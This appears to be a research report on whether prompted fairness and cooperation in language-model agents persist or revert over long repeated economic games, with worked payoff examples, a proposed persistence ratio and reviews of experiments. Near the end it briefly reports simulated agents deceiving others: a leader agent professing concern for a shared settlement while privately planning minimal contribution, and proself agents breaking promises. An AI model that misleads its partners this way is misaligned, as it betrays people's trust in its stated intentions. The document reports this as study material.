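# Drift and Reversion of Prompted Social Preferences in Language-Model Agents over Long Interactions

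## Prompted preferences, economic games and default behaviour

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message, making an offer or placing an order. The agent's operator, the company or person who deploys it, writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model reads before anything else. Operators can use it to tell the agent to be fair, generous, cooperative or selfish towards the people it deals with. A disposition set this way is a prompted preference. Researchers have studied whether prompted preferences work at first far more than whether they last. Few experiments vary both the preference and the number of rounds, so much of the evidence about persistence is indirect. It comes from models that hold a role in conversation, follow rules through a coding session or trade in a simulated market.

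Suppose a firm buys packing crates through such an agent, and the system prompt tells it to treat suppliers fairly. A crate is worth $100 to the firm and costs the supplier $60 to make, so any price in between leaves both better off. On the first order the agent offers $80, and each side gains $20. On the two-hundredth order, with the same system prompt and supplier, it offers $65, which gives the firm $35 and the supplier $5. The agent may have reverted to bargaining as it would without the instruction. But the supplier may also have delivered late for months, and a fair buyer could well pay less for worse service. The two prices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

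### What the agent reads at each step

A language model carries nothing over from one step to the next, and its parameters, the numbers set by training, do not change while it is in use. At every step, the surrounding program assembles a text called the context, passes it to the model and collects the output. The context contains the system prompt, then the record of the exchange so far (including the model's own earlier outputs), then the current request. The agent "remembers" its twelfth order only through what the program has put in the context about that order.

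In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) had models play a centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot, or to pass. The prompts in their appendix give the preference in the system prompt, then describe the earlier moves in plain sentences, such as that the model passed at node 1 and the other player passed at node 2. The model had not made the moves attributed to it. The researchers wrote the history themselves to get a choice at every node without playing the game out. An agent has no other record of its past, so a false history looks the same to it as a true one. GPT-5.4, for example, ended the game at the third node with near certainty when no preference was prompted, yet at the fifth node it was told that it had passed at the third.

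The program running a game also sets the history length, which is the number of past rounds an agent can see. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran groups of seven agents through fifteen rounds of a cooperation game. In each round, an agent received the rules, its own decisions, reasoning and results from the previous five rounds, and anonymised data about the other players. By round fifteen, it could no longer see its own first nine rounds.

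An operator who keeps the whole record has a different problem, which is its length. Suppose the crate buyer's system prompt runs to 100 words and each order adds 500 words of messages. By the two-hundredth order the record holds 99,500 words, and the system prompt makes up about a tenth of one percent of the context. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the program eventually has to cut the record or have the model write notes and pass those on instead. Most set-ups keep the system prompt word for word. If the instruction to be fair weakens, it is therefore still in the context, but something else there, or the context's length, has reduced its effect on the output.

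### The games

*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a survey of three decades of experiments, defines a person as having social preferences if what she wants depends on at least one other person's material payoff as well as her own. Economists test for this with small games played for real money. They usually have strangers play once and anonymously, because that rules out kindness motivated by the hope of a later return or a good reputation.

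The simplest of these games is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money between herself and a recipient who has no say. Someone who cares only about money keeps it all, so any gift reflects the player's preferences rather than strategy. The average human gift is around 20% according to Fehr and Charness, and 28% in a meta-study by Christoph Engel cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025). Einwiller and colleagues had eight language models, all from 2025 or earlier, play the dictator, and the typical choice was an even split.

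In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the proposer would offer the smallest amount possible and the responder would accept, but people usually offer far more. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) pooled earlier experiments and found that 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum and under 4% were below 20%. A generous offer can come from concern for fairness or from a selfish proposer's fear of rejection. Rejections are better evidence of social preferences, because the responder gives up money to prevent an unequal split. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people apply different norms to a human and to a model acting on their behalf in the dictator and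 ultimatum games, though they don't object to a model that enforces fairness as the second mover.

In the trust game, an investor sends some of her money to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount, often by three, and the trustee returns as much as he likes. If both start with $10 and the investor sends everything, the trustee holds $40. He can return $20, which leaves each of them with twice what they started with, or keep it all. The amount he returns measures his regard for the investor or his sense of obligation. The amount she sends reflects both her regard for him and her guess about what he will do.

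There is some evidence that a model's choices in these games share an internal basis. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derived a direction in a model's internal activity from its dictator-game choices. Adding that direction while the model played investor in the trust game raised the average investment from 16.4% of the endowment to 43.2%, and subtracting it cut the average to 2.8%. This shows that one direction can affect choices in more than one game, but not that a sentence in a system prompt acts through the same direction, because the intervention left the prompt unchanged.

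Public goods games extend the conflict to a group. In the version that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, each agent gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many, *c*, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so with all seven agents in one group a player earns:

payoff = (20 − c) + 1.6 × (sum of all contributions) / 7

Each player earns 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and keeps 20 if nobody contributes. But each token contributed returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the player who gave it, so a lone free-rider among six full contributors earns about 47 while the others earn about 27. Contributions therefore reflect a player's willingness to give up tokens for the group, but over many rounds they also reflect what the player has come to expect of the others. In groups of people, contributions typically start fairly high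 and decline as the rounds go by, even though people have no prompt whose effect could wear off.

The prisoner's dilemma has two players who each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs that matter here are the standard ones:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | player 3, partner 3 | player 0, partner 5 |
| **Player defects** | player 5, partner 0 | player 1, partner 1 |

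The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, with their conventional letters, are T = 5 for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection and S = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. If the game is played once, defecting earns more whatever the partner does (5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects), so a player who cooperates either has a social preference or is making a mistake.

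Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice even for a player with no concern for the partner. Suppose the partner cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Over ten rounds, a player who always cooperates gets 30 points, while one who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A selfish player should therefore cooperate until the tenth round, when defecting raises the total to 32. If both players know which round is last and both reason this way, they will both defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. This does not happen if the end is uncertain. Let δ be the chance that another round follows. Cooperating forever yields 3/(1 − δ) points on average, and defecting now yields 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation does at least as well whenever δ is one half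 or more.

Two hundred orders at a fair, steady $80 are weak evidence that the crate buyer has a fair disposition, because even a purely selfish buyer has a reason to keep paying a decent price when the supplier might walk away or cut corners. The one-shot games give clearer evidence about preferences, but they don't test whether those preferences last over a long relationship.

### Two ways to put a number on a preference

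Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. With *x* for a player's own payoff and *y* for the other's, the player acts as if maximising:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The weight α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β lies between 0 and 1. A player with both weights at zero is selfish. In the crate example, the buyer's utility is 20 at a price of $80, where the payoffs are equal, and 35 − 30β at $65. The buyer therefore prefers the fair price of $80 if its β is above 0.5. In the ultimatum game, a responder with α = 0.75 turns down any offer below 30% of the sum.

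A meta-analysis of 41 articles, described by Fehr and Charness, put the average weights at about 0.53 for being behind (α) and 0.33 for being ahead (β). (Fehr and Charness report the first as −0.53 because they write the formula with the opposite sign on α.) A dictator with a β of 0.33 would give nothing, because the formula is linear and predicts a gift of either nothing or half. Actual gifts are more spread out, and Fehr and Schmidt concede that some people's aversion to being ahead isn't linear.

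Because of this all-or-half property, the dictator game can fail to detect changes in a preference over time. An even split shows only that the model's β is at least 0.5. If a prompt raised β to 0.9 and it later fell to 0.6, the model would still split evenly.

Psychologists more often use social value orientation (SVO), which turns a set of choices into an angle. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, give people six lists of ways to allot points to themselves and a stranger, and compute:

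SVO° = arctan( (average to other − 50) / (average to self − 50) )

Someone who always picks the option that gives them the most points averages 92.5 and leaves the other person with an average between 44 and 56, which puts the angle within 8 degrees of zero. Murphy and colleagues classify people as competitive below −12.04 degrees, individualistic from −12.04 to 22.45, prosocial from 22.45 to 57.15, and altruistic above that. In their sample, about 59% were prosocial and 35% individualistic. The angles were also stable over a week. Of 46 people who took the test twice, a week apart, 41 landed in the same category, and the two sets of angles correlated at 0.915.

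Summarizing social preferences as a single angle loses some information. Fehr and Charness leave SVO out of their review of distributional preferences, arguing that it cannot identify inequality aversion. Murphy and colleagues had already partly addressed this problem with nine optional items that distinguish a wish for equality from a wish for the largest joint total, but studies that use only the six main items cannot make that distinction.

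The bigger problem with language models is that the angle changes with how the questionnaire is presented. Saponara and colleagues gave the test to eight models without prompting any preference. GPT-5.4 came out self-interested when it chose as a participant and prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose. Listing the same nine options in reverse order lowered the angle on average. A model's angle also did not predict how it played the centipede game. It is therefore safer to infer a model's preference from its choices in the game being studied. This report uses "social preference" in that sense, to mean the weight a decision-maker gives to others' outcomes, or to fairness between outcomes, as shown by its choices. This definition does not require the model to care about anyone.

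### Default, drift, reversion and strategic adaptation

The default is how the same model behaves in the same situation without a prompted preference. For example, the standard prompt in *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent's tendency to cooperate as a number, while a minimal version cuts the prompt to one line telling the model that it is an agent in a repeated public goods game.

Default behaviour differs widely between models. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, whose prompts suggested no goal, Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, while o1-mini contributed 5.4. Defaults also change between releases. Saponara and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 always passed in the version of the centipede game that ends in an even split, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took the pot from the third node on. Defaults can also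 depend on system-prompt text that does not state a preference. When Einwiller and colleagues replaced a one-line system prompt with the long general-purpose one used by DeepSeek, several models gave away more. Researchers therefore have to measure the default for each model in the set-up they use.

Drift is any change over time in the preference behind an agent's choices. Reversion is drift towards the model's default. For example, if a model splits evenly by default and a firm tells it to squeeze suppliers, reversion would make it increasingly generous to them. Strategic adaptation is a change in choices caused by what the partner did, with the preference unchanged, as when the crate buyer pays less because deliveries come late.

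To tell whether the $65 offer is reversion, one has to compare it with what the model would offer on the two-hundredth order with the same 199 orders in its context but no line about fairness. The price an unprompted agent offers on day one is not a suitable baseline, because a long record can also change the default.

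## Telling drift from a reasonable response to the partner

An agent that cooperates less and less as the rounds go by may still have the preference it started with. The prisoner's dilemma shows how. Take a player with Fehr and Schmidt's utility function and set both weights, the dislike of being behind (α) and the dislike of being ahead (β), to 0.5. With the standard payoffs, each outcome is worth this much to the player:

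| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.5 |
| **Player defects** | 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperating is worth more than defecting when the partner cooperates (3 versus 2.5), but less when the partner defects (−2.5 versus 1). If the partner switches from cooperation to defection halfway through a game, the player's cooperation rate drops from 100% to zero, even though α and β have not changed.

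The player cooperates with a cooperator only if β is at least 0.4, the point at which 5 − 5β falls to 3. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human estimates of 0.2 to 0.3, so most people seem to fall below this threshold. Even a player above it can switch to defection without any lasting change in the partner. Because both players move at the same time, the player has to guess what the partner will do. If *p* is the probability it puts on the partner cooperating, cooperation is worth 5.5*p* − 2.5 on average and defection is worth 1.5*p* + 1, so cooperation is better only when *p* is above 0.875. A single defection by the partner is enough to make the player defect if it lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0.8.

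The same thing happens gradually in groups. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. Some players were language models, and others were simple programs that followed a rule of conditional cooperation, giving more when the others gave more. The programs' contributions fell from 48% of their endowment to 7%, though their rule never changed. Any rule under which players give slightly less than the others gave will produce this decline. For example, if every player gives 81% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall from 48% to 7% in nine steps.

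### The same record with and without the instruction

The test for the two-hundredth crate order, which keeps the record fixed and changes only the prompt, isolates drift in any game. At round 40, for example, an experimenter gives the model the same record many times with the line about fairness and many times without it, then compares the model's next choices. The partner's conduct is the same in both cases, so any difference is the remaining effect of the instruction. Repeating the test at round 1 and at several later rounds shows whether that effect shrinks.

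Running two separate games, one with the instruction and one without, shows an operator how much the instruction raised or lowered earnings overall, but not whether the instruction itself has weakened. A fair agent and a default agent treat their partners differently, and the partners respond differently, so by round 40 the two agents are reacting to different histories.

The fixed record has a weakness too. The prompted agent made the past moves in it, so the copy without the instruction reads 39 rounds of its own apparently fair conduct and may continue it. The two copies then choose alike because the record has the same effect as the instruction. The converse test, which keeps the prompt and replaces the agent's memory, helps show how much the record contributes.

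The comparison is also uninformative when fair and selfish players would act the same way. Against a partner who is certain to defect, the fair player in the table defects, and so does a purely selfish one. Deleting the fairness line then changes nothing, even if the instruction's influence hasn't weakened. The experimenter has to test where the two would act differently, for instance after a run of cooperative rounds, or by adding the same new one-shot decision to both copies.

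Statistics offer another route. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate a model's preferences together with its habits and mistakes. They assume that it puts weights on its own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, and that it then picks moves roughly as follows:

probability of a move ∝ exp(λ × value of the move + *b* × [1 if it repeats the last move, otherwise 0])

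Here λ is how closely choices follow values, and *b* is the tendency to repeat a move. Without *b*, an agent that gives five tokens every round out of habit would appear to have a firm preference for giving five. Other parameters allow for looking only one round ahead, discounting later rounds and occasionally choosing at random. The value of a move depends on how the partner will respond, so the same weights can favour different moves against different partners.

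This approach has limits as a test of drift. The researchers scripted the partners and disclosed the script to the model, which nobody can do with a real supplier. Their games also lasted five rounds at most, and they fitted one set of weights to each combination of model, persona and game. Testing for drift would require fitting separate weights to the early and late rounds of a much longer game.

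### The persistence ratio

The persistence ratio is this text's own measure and not a standard one. It puts the comparison into a single number:

persistence ratio at round *t* = (prompted choice − default choice at round *t*) / (prompted choice − default choice at round 1)

The default choice at round *t* is the choice of the copy that reads the same record without the instruction. Suppose an operator tells an agent to share money equally. At round 1 the agent gives away 50% and the copy gives 30%. At round 40 they give 36% and 32%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 4, so the ratio is 4/20 = 0.2, and a fifth of the instruction's original effect remains. The ratio is 1 when the effect is as large as at the start and 0 when the instruction makes no difference.

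The ratio can mislead when the default moves. If the prompted agent still gives 50% at round 40 but the default has risen to 50%, the ratio is 0, although the agent does exactly what it did in round 1. The opposite can happen as well. If the prompted agent falls to 36% while the default falls to 16%, the ratio is 1, although the agent has stopped sharing equally. Researchers should therefore also report how far the agent is from the instructed target:

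| | Prompted share | Default share | Persistence ratio | Distance from 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50% | 30% | 1 | 0 points |
| Round 40, instruction fades | 36% | 32% | 0.2 | 14 points |
| Round 40, default rises | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 points |
| Round 40, both fall | 36% | 16% | 1 | 14 points |

A default measured in round 1 can be a poor guide to a model's behavior by round 10. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, which gave the models a neutral persona, seven of the eleven models with complete data contributed more at the end than at the start. Gemma 2 9B went from 50% of its endowment to 99%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 55% to 97%. Three did not change and one contributed less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise classed Llama-3.3-70B as increasingly cooperative and o1-mini as increasingly defecting, and the patterns largely held when they changed the multiplier, the endowment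 and the cost of punishing others. In both studies the models play one another, so the trends combine any drift with each model's response to the rest of the group.

Distance from the target is hard to measure for a prompt like "be fair", which doesn't imply a number the way "give half" does. A fair price for a supplier who delivers late may well be below $80. The target then depends on what the partner did, which the matched comparison was meant to control for. It makes sense to report both measures, because each works in a case where the other fails.

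The ratio also needs a sizeable gap at round 1, because it divides by that gap. Five of the twelve models in Bin Tareaf's study cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma by default. Telling such a model to cooperate would create no gap at round 1, so the ratio would be undefined.

### Putting questions to a copy of the agent

Researchers can also ask an agent about its preferences partway through a game. Asking in the game itself would add the question and answer to the context, where they could act as a reminder. Side-channel probing avoids this by asking a copy of the agent. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, use it in a system that generates conversations between a model playing a client with an assigned persona and a second model that responds. At set points, they question the client's model in a separate call, with the same system prompt and the whole conversation so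 far, so its answers never enter the conversation. They ask what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it at this stage of life.

To score the answers, Luo and Laban convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare it with the answer given before the conversation began:

drift = 1 − cos(angle between the two embeddings)

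A score of 0 means that the embeddings point the same way. In conversations of up to 20 messages between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, with the history recorded in the usual way, the score rose gradually. That is evidence about personas made up of a job, a mood and a worry, and only indirect evidence about social preferences. The score also has no direction. An agent that has reverted to its default and one that has picked up its partner's outlook could get the same score, unless the experimenter also measures the distance to the unprompted model's answers. (Studies of personas in long dialogues use a related device, placing test questions after a stretch of conversation.)

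A more basic problem is that an agent's answers may not match its moves. Abels and colleagues had three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, make fifteen sets of one-off allocation choices and play three games with a partner. Without a prompted preference, all three weighed the partner's payoff about equally with their own in the allocation choices. In the games, their moves implied a weight close to zero on the partner's payoff. The models also earned more for themselves in the final round of every game than their allocation choices predicted.

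Suppose an operator tells one of these models to weigh a supplier's payoff equally with its own, and the instruction then stops working entirely. The model's moves should become almost selfish, but its answers to allocation questions should stay about the same, because equal weight is already its default when answering them. A side-channel questionnaire would therefore not detect the reversion. This prediction follows from the two sets of estimates, but no one has tested it, and it assumes that the defaults found in short games carry over to long ones.

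Answers and moves agree better when the prompt states a preference. Abels and colleagues wrote personas with different intended weights. Personas meant to care only about their own payoff had an average estimated weight on the partner of 0.05 in games and 0.01 in the allocation choices, while those meant to care only about the partner's payoff had average weights of 0.93 and 0.96. Agreement was worse for some other goals. A persona meant to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.95 in the allocation choices but 0.42 in a game about harvesting a shared resource.

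A model's answers and moves can diverge for several reasons. An allocation question usually isolates one trade-off, while in a game several goals compete and the best move depends on what the partner will do. The answer format also matters. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked sixteen values in the abstract with the values that their choices in moral dilemmas favoured. The two rankings agreed much better when models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and for Llama-3.1-405B the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few clear choices remained to rank. Some of the apparent gap between what a model says and what it does therefore comes from the answer options it is given.

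It seems better to use a move from the game as the probe. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave a model single decisions in isolation. The model could keep a credit or give it up so that its partner received three, and the prompt sometimes included a report that the partner had kept a credit earlier. The model's responses predicted the total effect of such reports in a full game among eight agents, apart from the last round. The prediction also matched the result with 64 agents, but no report reached any decision in that game, so there was no effect to predict. The evidence is limited to one informative group size, but it suggests that responses to this kind of probe can predict behavior in the full game.

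### Other changes that look like drift

Cooperation can drop suddenly in a known last round, as backward induction would explain. Wu and Xiao found that giving collapsed in the final round when agents knew which round it was, and they recommend that researchers exclude final rounds or report them separately. Some models may also defect at the end because they are imitating the familiar experiment. In Bin Tareaf's tests, three of ten models defected in the final round even with no incentive to do so. If an experiment compares round 1 with the last round, this effect can be mistaken for the instruction losing its influence. Hiding the end point or ending the game at random avoids the effect.

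Errors in reading the rules are harder to spot because they can look like preferences. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prompt and changed nothing else, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. In an ultimatum game where refusing an offer paid a guaranteed 40 points, Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even those of 10 points. It probably did not use the rules at all, though its choices could be mistaken for unusual generosity towards the proposer. A constant error affects the copies with and without the instruction alike, but an error that grows with the length of the record may not. Experimenters can check for a growing error by asking a copy, at early and late rounds, to state the payoffs and recall the partner's last move.

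Sampling noise can hide drift or look like it. Wu and Xiao collected 24 decisions for most conditions. If a model gives half the time, 24 decisions yield an estimate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. In three separate batches, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 the same question, stating a population of 200 and saying nothing about the partner, and it gave 12, 17 and 19 times out of 24. Chance alone could produce that spread. Their conditions mostly differed by far more, so 24 decisions were enough to tell them apart, but far too few for the 4-point gap in the example above. If those shares were frequencies of a yes-or-no choice, bringing the standard error of the gap down to 2 points would take about 1,100 decisions per copy.

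The model itself can also change, because developers update the systems behind a product name, and researchers may not notice. In Wu and Xiao's study, the rate of giving with no information about the partner rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days under an unchanged model name. Their log lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the earliest calls, on 12 July 2026, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 13 July, but they did not record which model answered each of the earliest calls. A new model may therefore explain the jump. Whatever the cause, the shift of about 33 percentage points is larger than the effect of the instruction in the worked example.

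The differences between conditions were steadier. A report that the current partner had kept a credit still reduced giving after the change, and the same report about someone else still made no detectable difference. So it is safer to run the copies with and without the instruction on the same day than to compare today's prompted agent with last month's default. If an agent's orders stretch over months, the operator can also rerun the first order's context on the day of the two-hundredth order. If the first offer now differs by more than sampling noise can explain, the served model or its settings have changed, because that context contains none of the later orders.

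## What prompted players do from the first round to the last

No one seems to have published a matched comparison of players with and without a prompted social preference over fifty rounds or more. One may have been overlooked, because researchers study this question under several names, including persona prompting, role prompting and steering. The nearest studies mostly either measure a prompted preference in detail in a single short game or follow prompted players for six to fifteen rounds.

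### Human profiles in the centipede game

Saponara and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of whether a prompt can set a social preference. In their centipede game, two players take turns at six nodes, choosing whether to take the pot or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 at each node. Whoever takes it gets 75%, and the other player gets 25%. If both keep passing to the end, they get nothing in the zero-end version and split the pot evenly in the fair-end version. The researchers compared the models with 164 people who had played the zero-end version and 162 who had played the fair-end version.

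Without a prompted preference, the eight models played very differently. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B took the pot almost every time at most nodes, which is close to what game theory prescribes for selfish players. GPT-5.4 took it from the third node on. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game but started taking in the second half of the zero-end game. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama-3.3-70B were less likely to take at the fourth node, where they moved as the second player. Most models played the two versions almost alike, while people responded to the different endings.

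The researchers then prompted the model with human profiles, based on the 56 different patterns of answers that people in the sample had given on the social value orientation test. For each pattern, the system prompt listed the six choices, stated the resulting angle and its label, and told the model to act accordingly in other tasks. The researchers averaged the model's play over the patterns, giving more weight to the common ones. They measured error as the average gap, across nodes, between the model's and humans' probabilities of taking. The profiles cut this error by 36% on average in the fair-end game and by 25% in the zero-end game.

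The models had started far from the human data, though, and many stayed there. Even with the profiles, six of the eight models matched people less closely in the zero-end game than a player who tosses a coin at every node. GPT-5.4 Mini matched people best in the fair-end game, yet it passed a comprehension test of the rules less than a quarter of the time. A good match to people therefore doesn't show that a model was reasoning through the game.

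The direction of the effect is more convincing. The more prosocial the profile, the less likely the models were to take the pot, at every node except the last one of the zero-end game. Passing there leaves both players with nothing, so taking is the considerate choice, and the prosocial profiles made taking slightly more likely. The prompt seems to have produced something closer to a concern for both payoffs than a rule to always pass.

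The models also tended to take more often at later nodes, whatever their profile. A constant preference can produce this pattern because passing puts more points at risk at later nodes, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that a prosocial prompt is wearing off. At the first node, a player who passes gets 20 points instead of 30 if the other player then takes. At the third node, she gets 40 instead of 90. At either node, she gets 60 more points than by taking at once if the other player passes and she takes on her next turn. A player who cares only about her own points should therefore pass at the first node if she thinks the other player has at least a 1 in 7 chance of passing, but at the third node only if she thinks the chance is at least 5 in 11.

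These results don't show whether a profile would last, because the researchers asked for each decision separately, after at most five invented moves. But the method would suit a study of persistence, since the model reads the same invented history with and without the profile. Researchers could make the same comparison with an invented record of two hundred orders.

Saponara and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models' ability to turn a described preference into matching choices, rather than to stable underlying preferences, because the models' own questionnaire angles were so unstable. If that is right, the agent depends on the description in its context and has no settled disposition to fall back on if the description loses influence.

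### Six rounds with the same partner

Giving a model a role and then watching it play dates back to GPT-3.5. In *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behaviour in Large Language Models Using Experimental Economics* (2023), researchers gave GPT-3.5 an altruistic, selfish, competitive, mixed or neutral role, then had it play six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat (copying the other player's previous move). Altruistic players cooperated in 90% of rounds, neutral ones in 53% and selfish ones in 15%.

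Scripted partners make it easier to separate the effect of the role from the response to the partner. The altruistic players cooperated in 88% of rounds with a partner who always cooperated and in 92% with one who always defected, so the partner's behaviour hardly affected them. The selfish players almost never cooperated with a constant cooperator, but they cooperated in 29% of rounds with a constant defector, even though doing so can only lose points. The selfish role may have weakened after a few bad rounds, with the model moving towards its more cooperative default, or the model may have been trying to coax the partner into cooperating. The results give only totals over six rounds, so they don't show when the selfish players cooperated.

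The default can also be uncertain, as results for the three neutral prompts show. Against a constant cooperator, agents cooperated in 93% of rounds under one neutral prompt and in about 44% under the other two. Against a constant defector, they cooperated in 32%, 59% and 51% of rounds under the same three prompts. Reversion towards the default could therefore mean something different for each prompt.

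Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, expanded the 2023 design to fifteen role prompts, such as a "selfless philanthropist" and a "ruthless equities trader", and three releases of GPT-3.5. They also varied details that should not matter, such as capital letters, the labels of the two actions and the order in which the prompt listed them. Altruistic players cooperated in 67% of rounds, neutral ones in 56% and selfish ones in 41%, so the gap between altruistic and selfish players fell from 75 points in the 2023 study to 26. Too much changed between the two studies to say why the gap shrank, but the difference shows that the size of a prompted effect can vary a great deal, apart from whether the effect persists.

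Their prompt also contained a competing goal. It told every player, including the philanthropist, that the object was to earn as much money as possible and that its decisions should be consistent with its role. Phelps and Russell gave every group the same goal so that only the role would differ between groups. An operator's prompt may well contain a similar conflict, for example if it tells the crate buyer to be fair and to keep costs down.

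In a one-shot dictator game, altruistic players gave 44% on average and neutral ones 18%, a gap of 26 points. The gap was only 11 points in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The smaller gap does not show that the role wore off over six rounds, because repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, which may raise the baseline, and giving money and choosing to cooperate are different measures. With the newest of the three model releases, altruistic players cooperated at least 75% of the time whether or not their partner did, while with the older two they cooperated less with uncooperative partners.

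Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, come closest to the comparison that a persistence ratio requires. They had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games with a selfish persona, an unselfish persona or none, and analysed play round by round. Both players started with 12 points. The investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, and the game tripled the amount sent. Some games lasted one round, some lasted six, and in others a die roll could end the game after any round. The researchers collected the data through the public chat websites between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe models that developers have long since replaced.

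The persona affected the amounts more than the choice of chatbot or game did, and about 2 to 2.5 times as much as the choice of chatbot. But how much a persona could change depended on the model's default. In the first round of the six-round game, ChatGPT-4 as trustee returned 51% of its points with no persona, 53% with an unselfish persona and 19% with a selfish one. The selfish persona's effect of 32 percentage points could shrink over time, while the unselfish persona's effect was only 2 percentage points to begin with. An operator who asks an already generous model to be generous could see it stay generous for the whole game without learning whether the instruction still had any effect.

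Over the six rounds, the chatbots' amounts changed little compared with people's. Among the 82 women in the human data, an investor sent about 14% more after the trustee returned 10% more. Without a persona, the chatbots mostly showed no such response, or showed one that disappeared in the version with the die. With personas, ChatGPT-4 responded to its partner somewhat more consistently.

Steady play for six rounds is weak evidence that the chatbot would keep following its instructions, because each request had it play five whole games against itself, choosing the moves of both investor and trustee. An agent with a real partner has to respond to moves it didn't choose, which is one of the main things that could make it depart from its instructions. As investor, the selfish version of Claude also sent 20% of its points in the one-shot game, 66% in the six-round game and 18% in the version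 with the die. Such large differences between similar games make it hard to notice a gradual change within any one of them.

The order of the instructions also matters. The researchers first had each chatbot play with no persona, then asked it in the same conversation to play again as a selfish or unselfish person. The personas changed its behaviour despite this earlier play, which suggests that a fresh instruction can override a record that points the other way. The crate buyer, by contrast, receives its instruction first and builds up a record afterwards.

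### Nine to fifteen rounds

Studies of longer games with prompted players mostly report averages or totals. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash play all five settlers in Port of Mars. In this nine-round game, players divide their time between maintaining a shared settlement and earning points for themselves. Each player's prompt described social value orientation and assigned the player an angle between −15 and 60 degrees. The −15-degree player spent about 3 blocks of time per round on the settlement and finished with an average of 10 points, while the 60-degree player spent about 7 and finished with an average of 4.

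The difference of 4 blocks per round is an average, so the difference could have changed a lot over the game. It could have been 4 in every round, or it could have started at 8 and fallen by one each round to zero in the ninth. The study also compares prompted players with one another and not with an unprompted player, so its results cannot show how far any of them moved towards the default.

The set-up also favoured persistence, because each prompt restated the player's identity. The researchers had found that the model played badly and forgot rules when given the full history, and behaved inconsistently from round to round when given none, so they gave it a summary of the previous round and the player's own plans. An agent therefore always read its identity next to a fairly short text, rather than once at the top of a record of two hundred orders.

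The settlement survived in 81% of games, more often than in recent human experiments. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the model may have a prosocial tendency that the prompts could not fully override. They also suggest that the regular planning meetings may have helped, and survival fell to 71% without them. Their transcripts show that an agent's statements can be misleading evidence of its preferences. In one game the −15-degree player, acting as leader, told the others that the settlement's health came first while privately planning to make only a minimal contribution to it.

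Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, had three agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trade resources for ten rounds. Each agent produced one resource, and a mix of resources was worth more than the same number of units of one kind. The agents negotiated, then decided separately what to hand over, so they could break their promises. "Proself" agents often delivered less than they had promised, while "prosocial" agents mostly delivered exactly what they had agreed. Prosocial agents ended with resources worth 343 on average, compared with 300 for proself agents.

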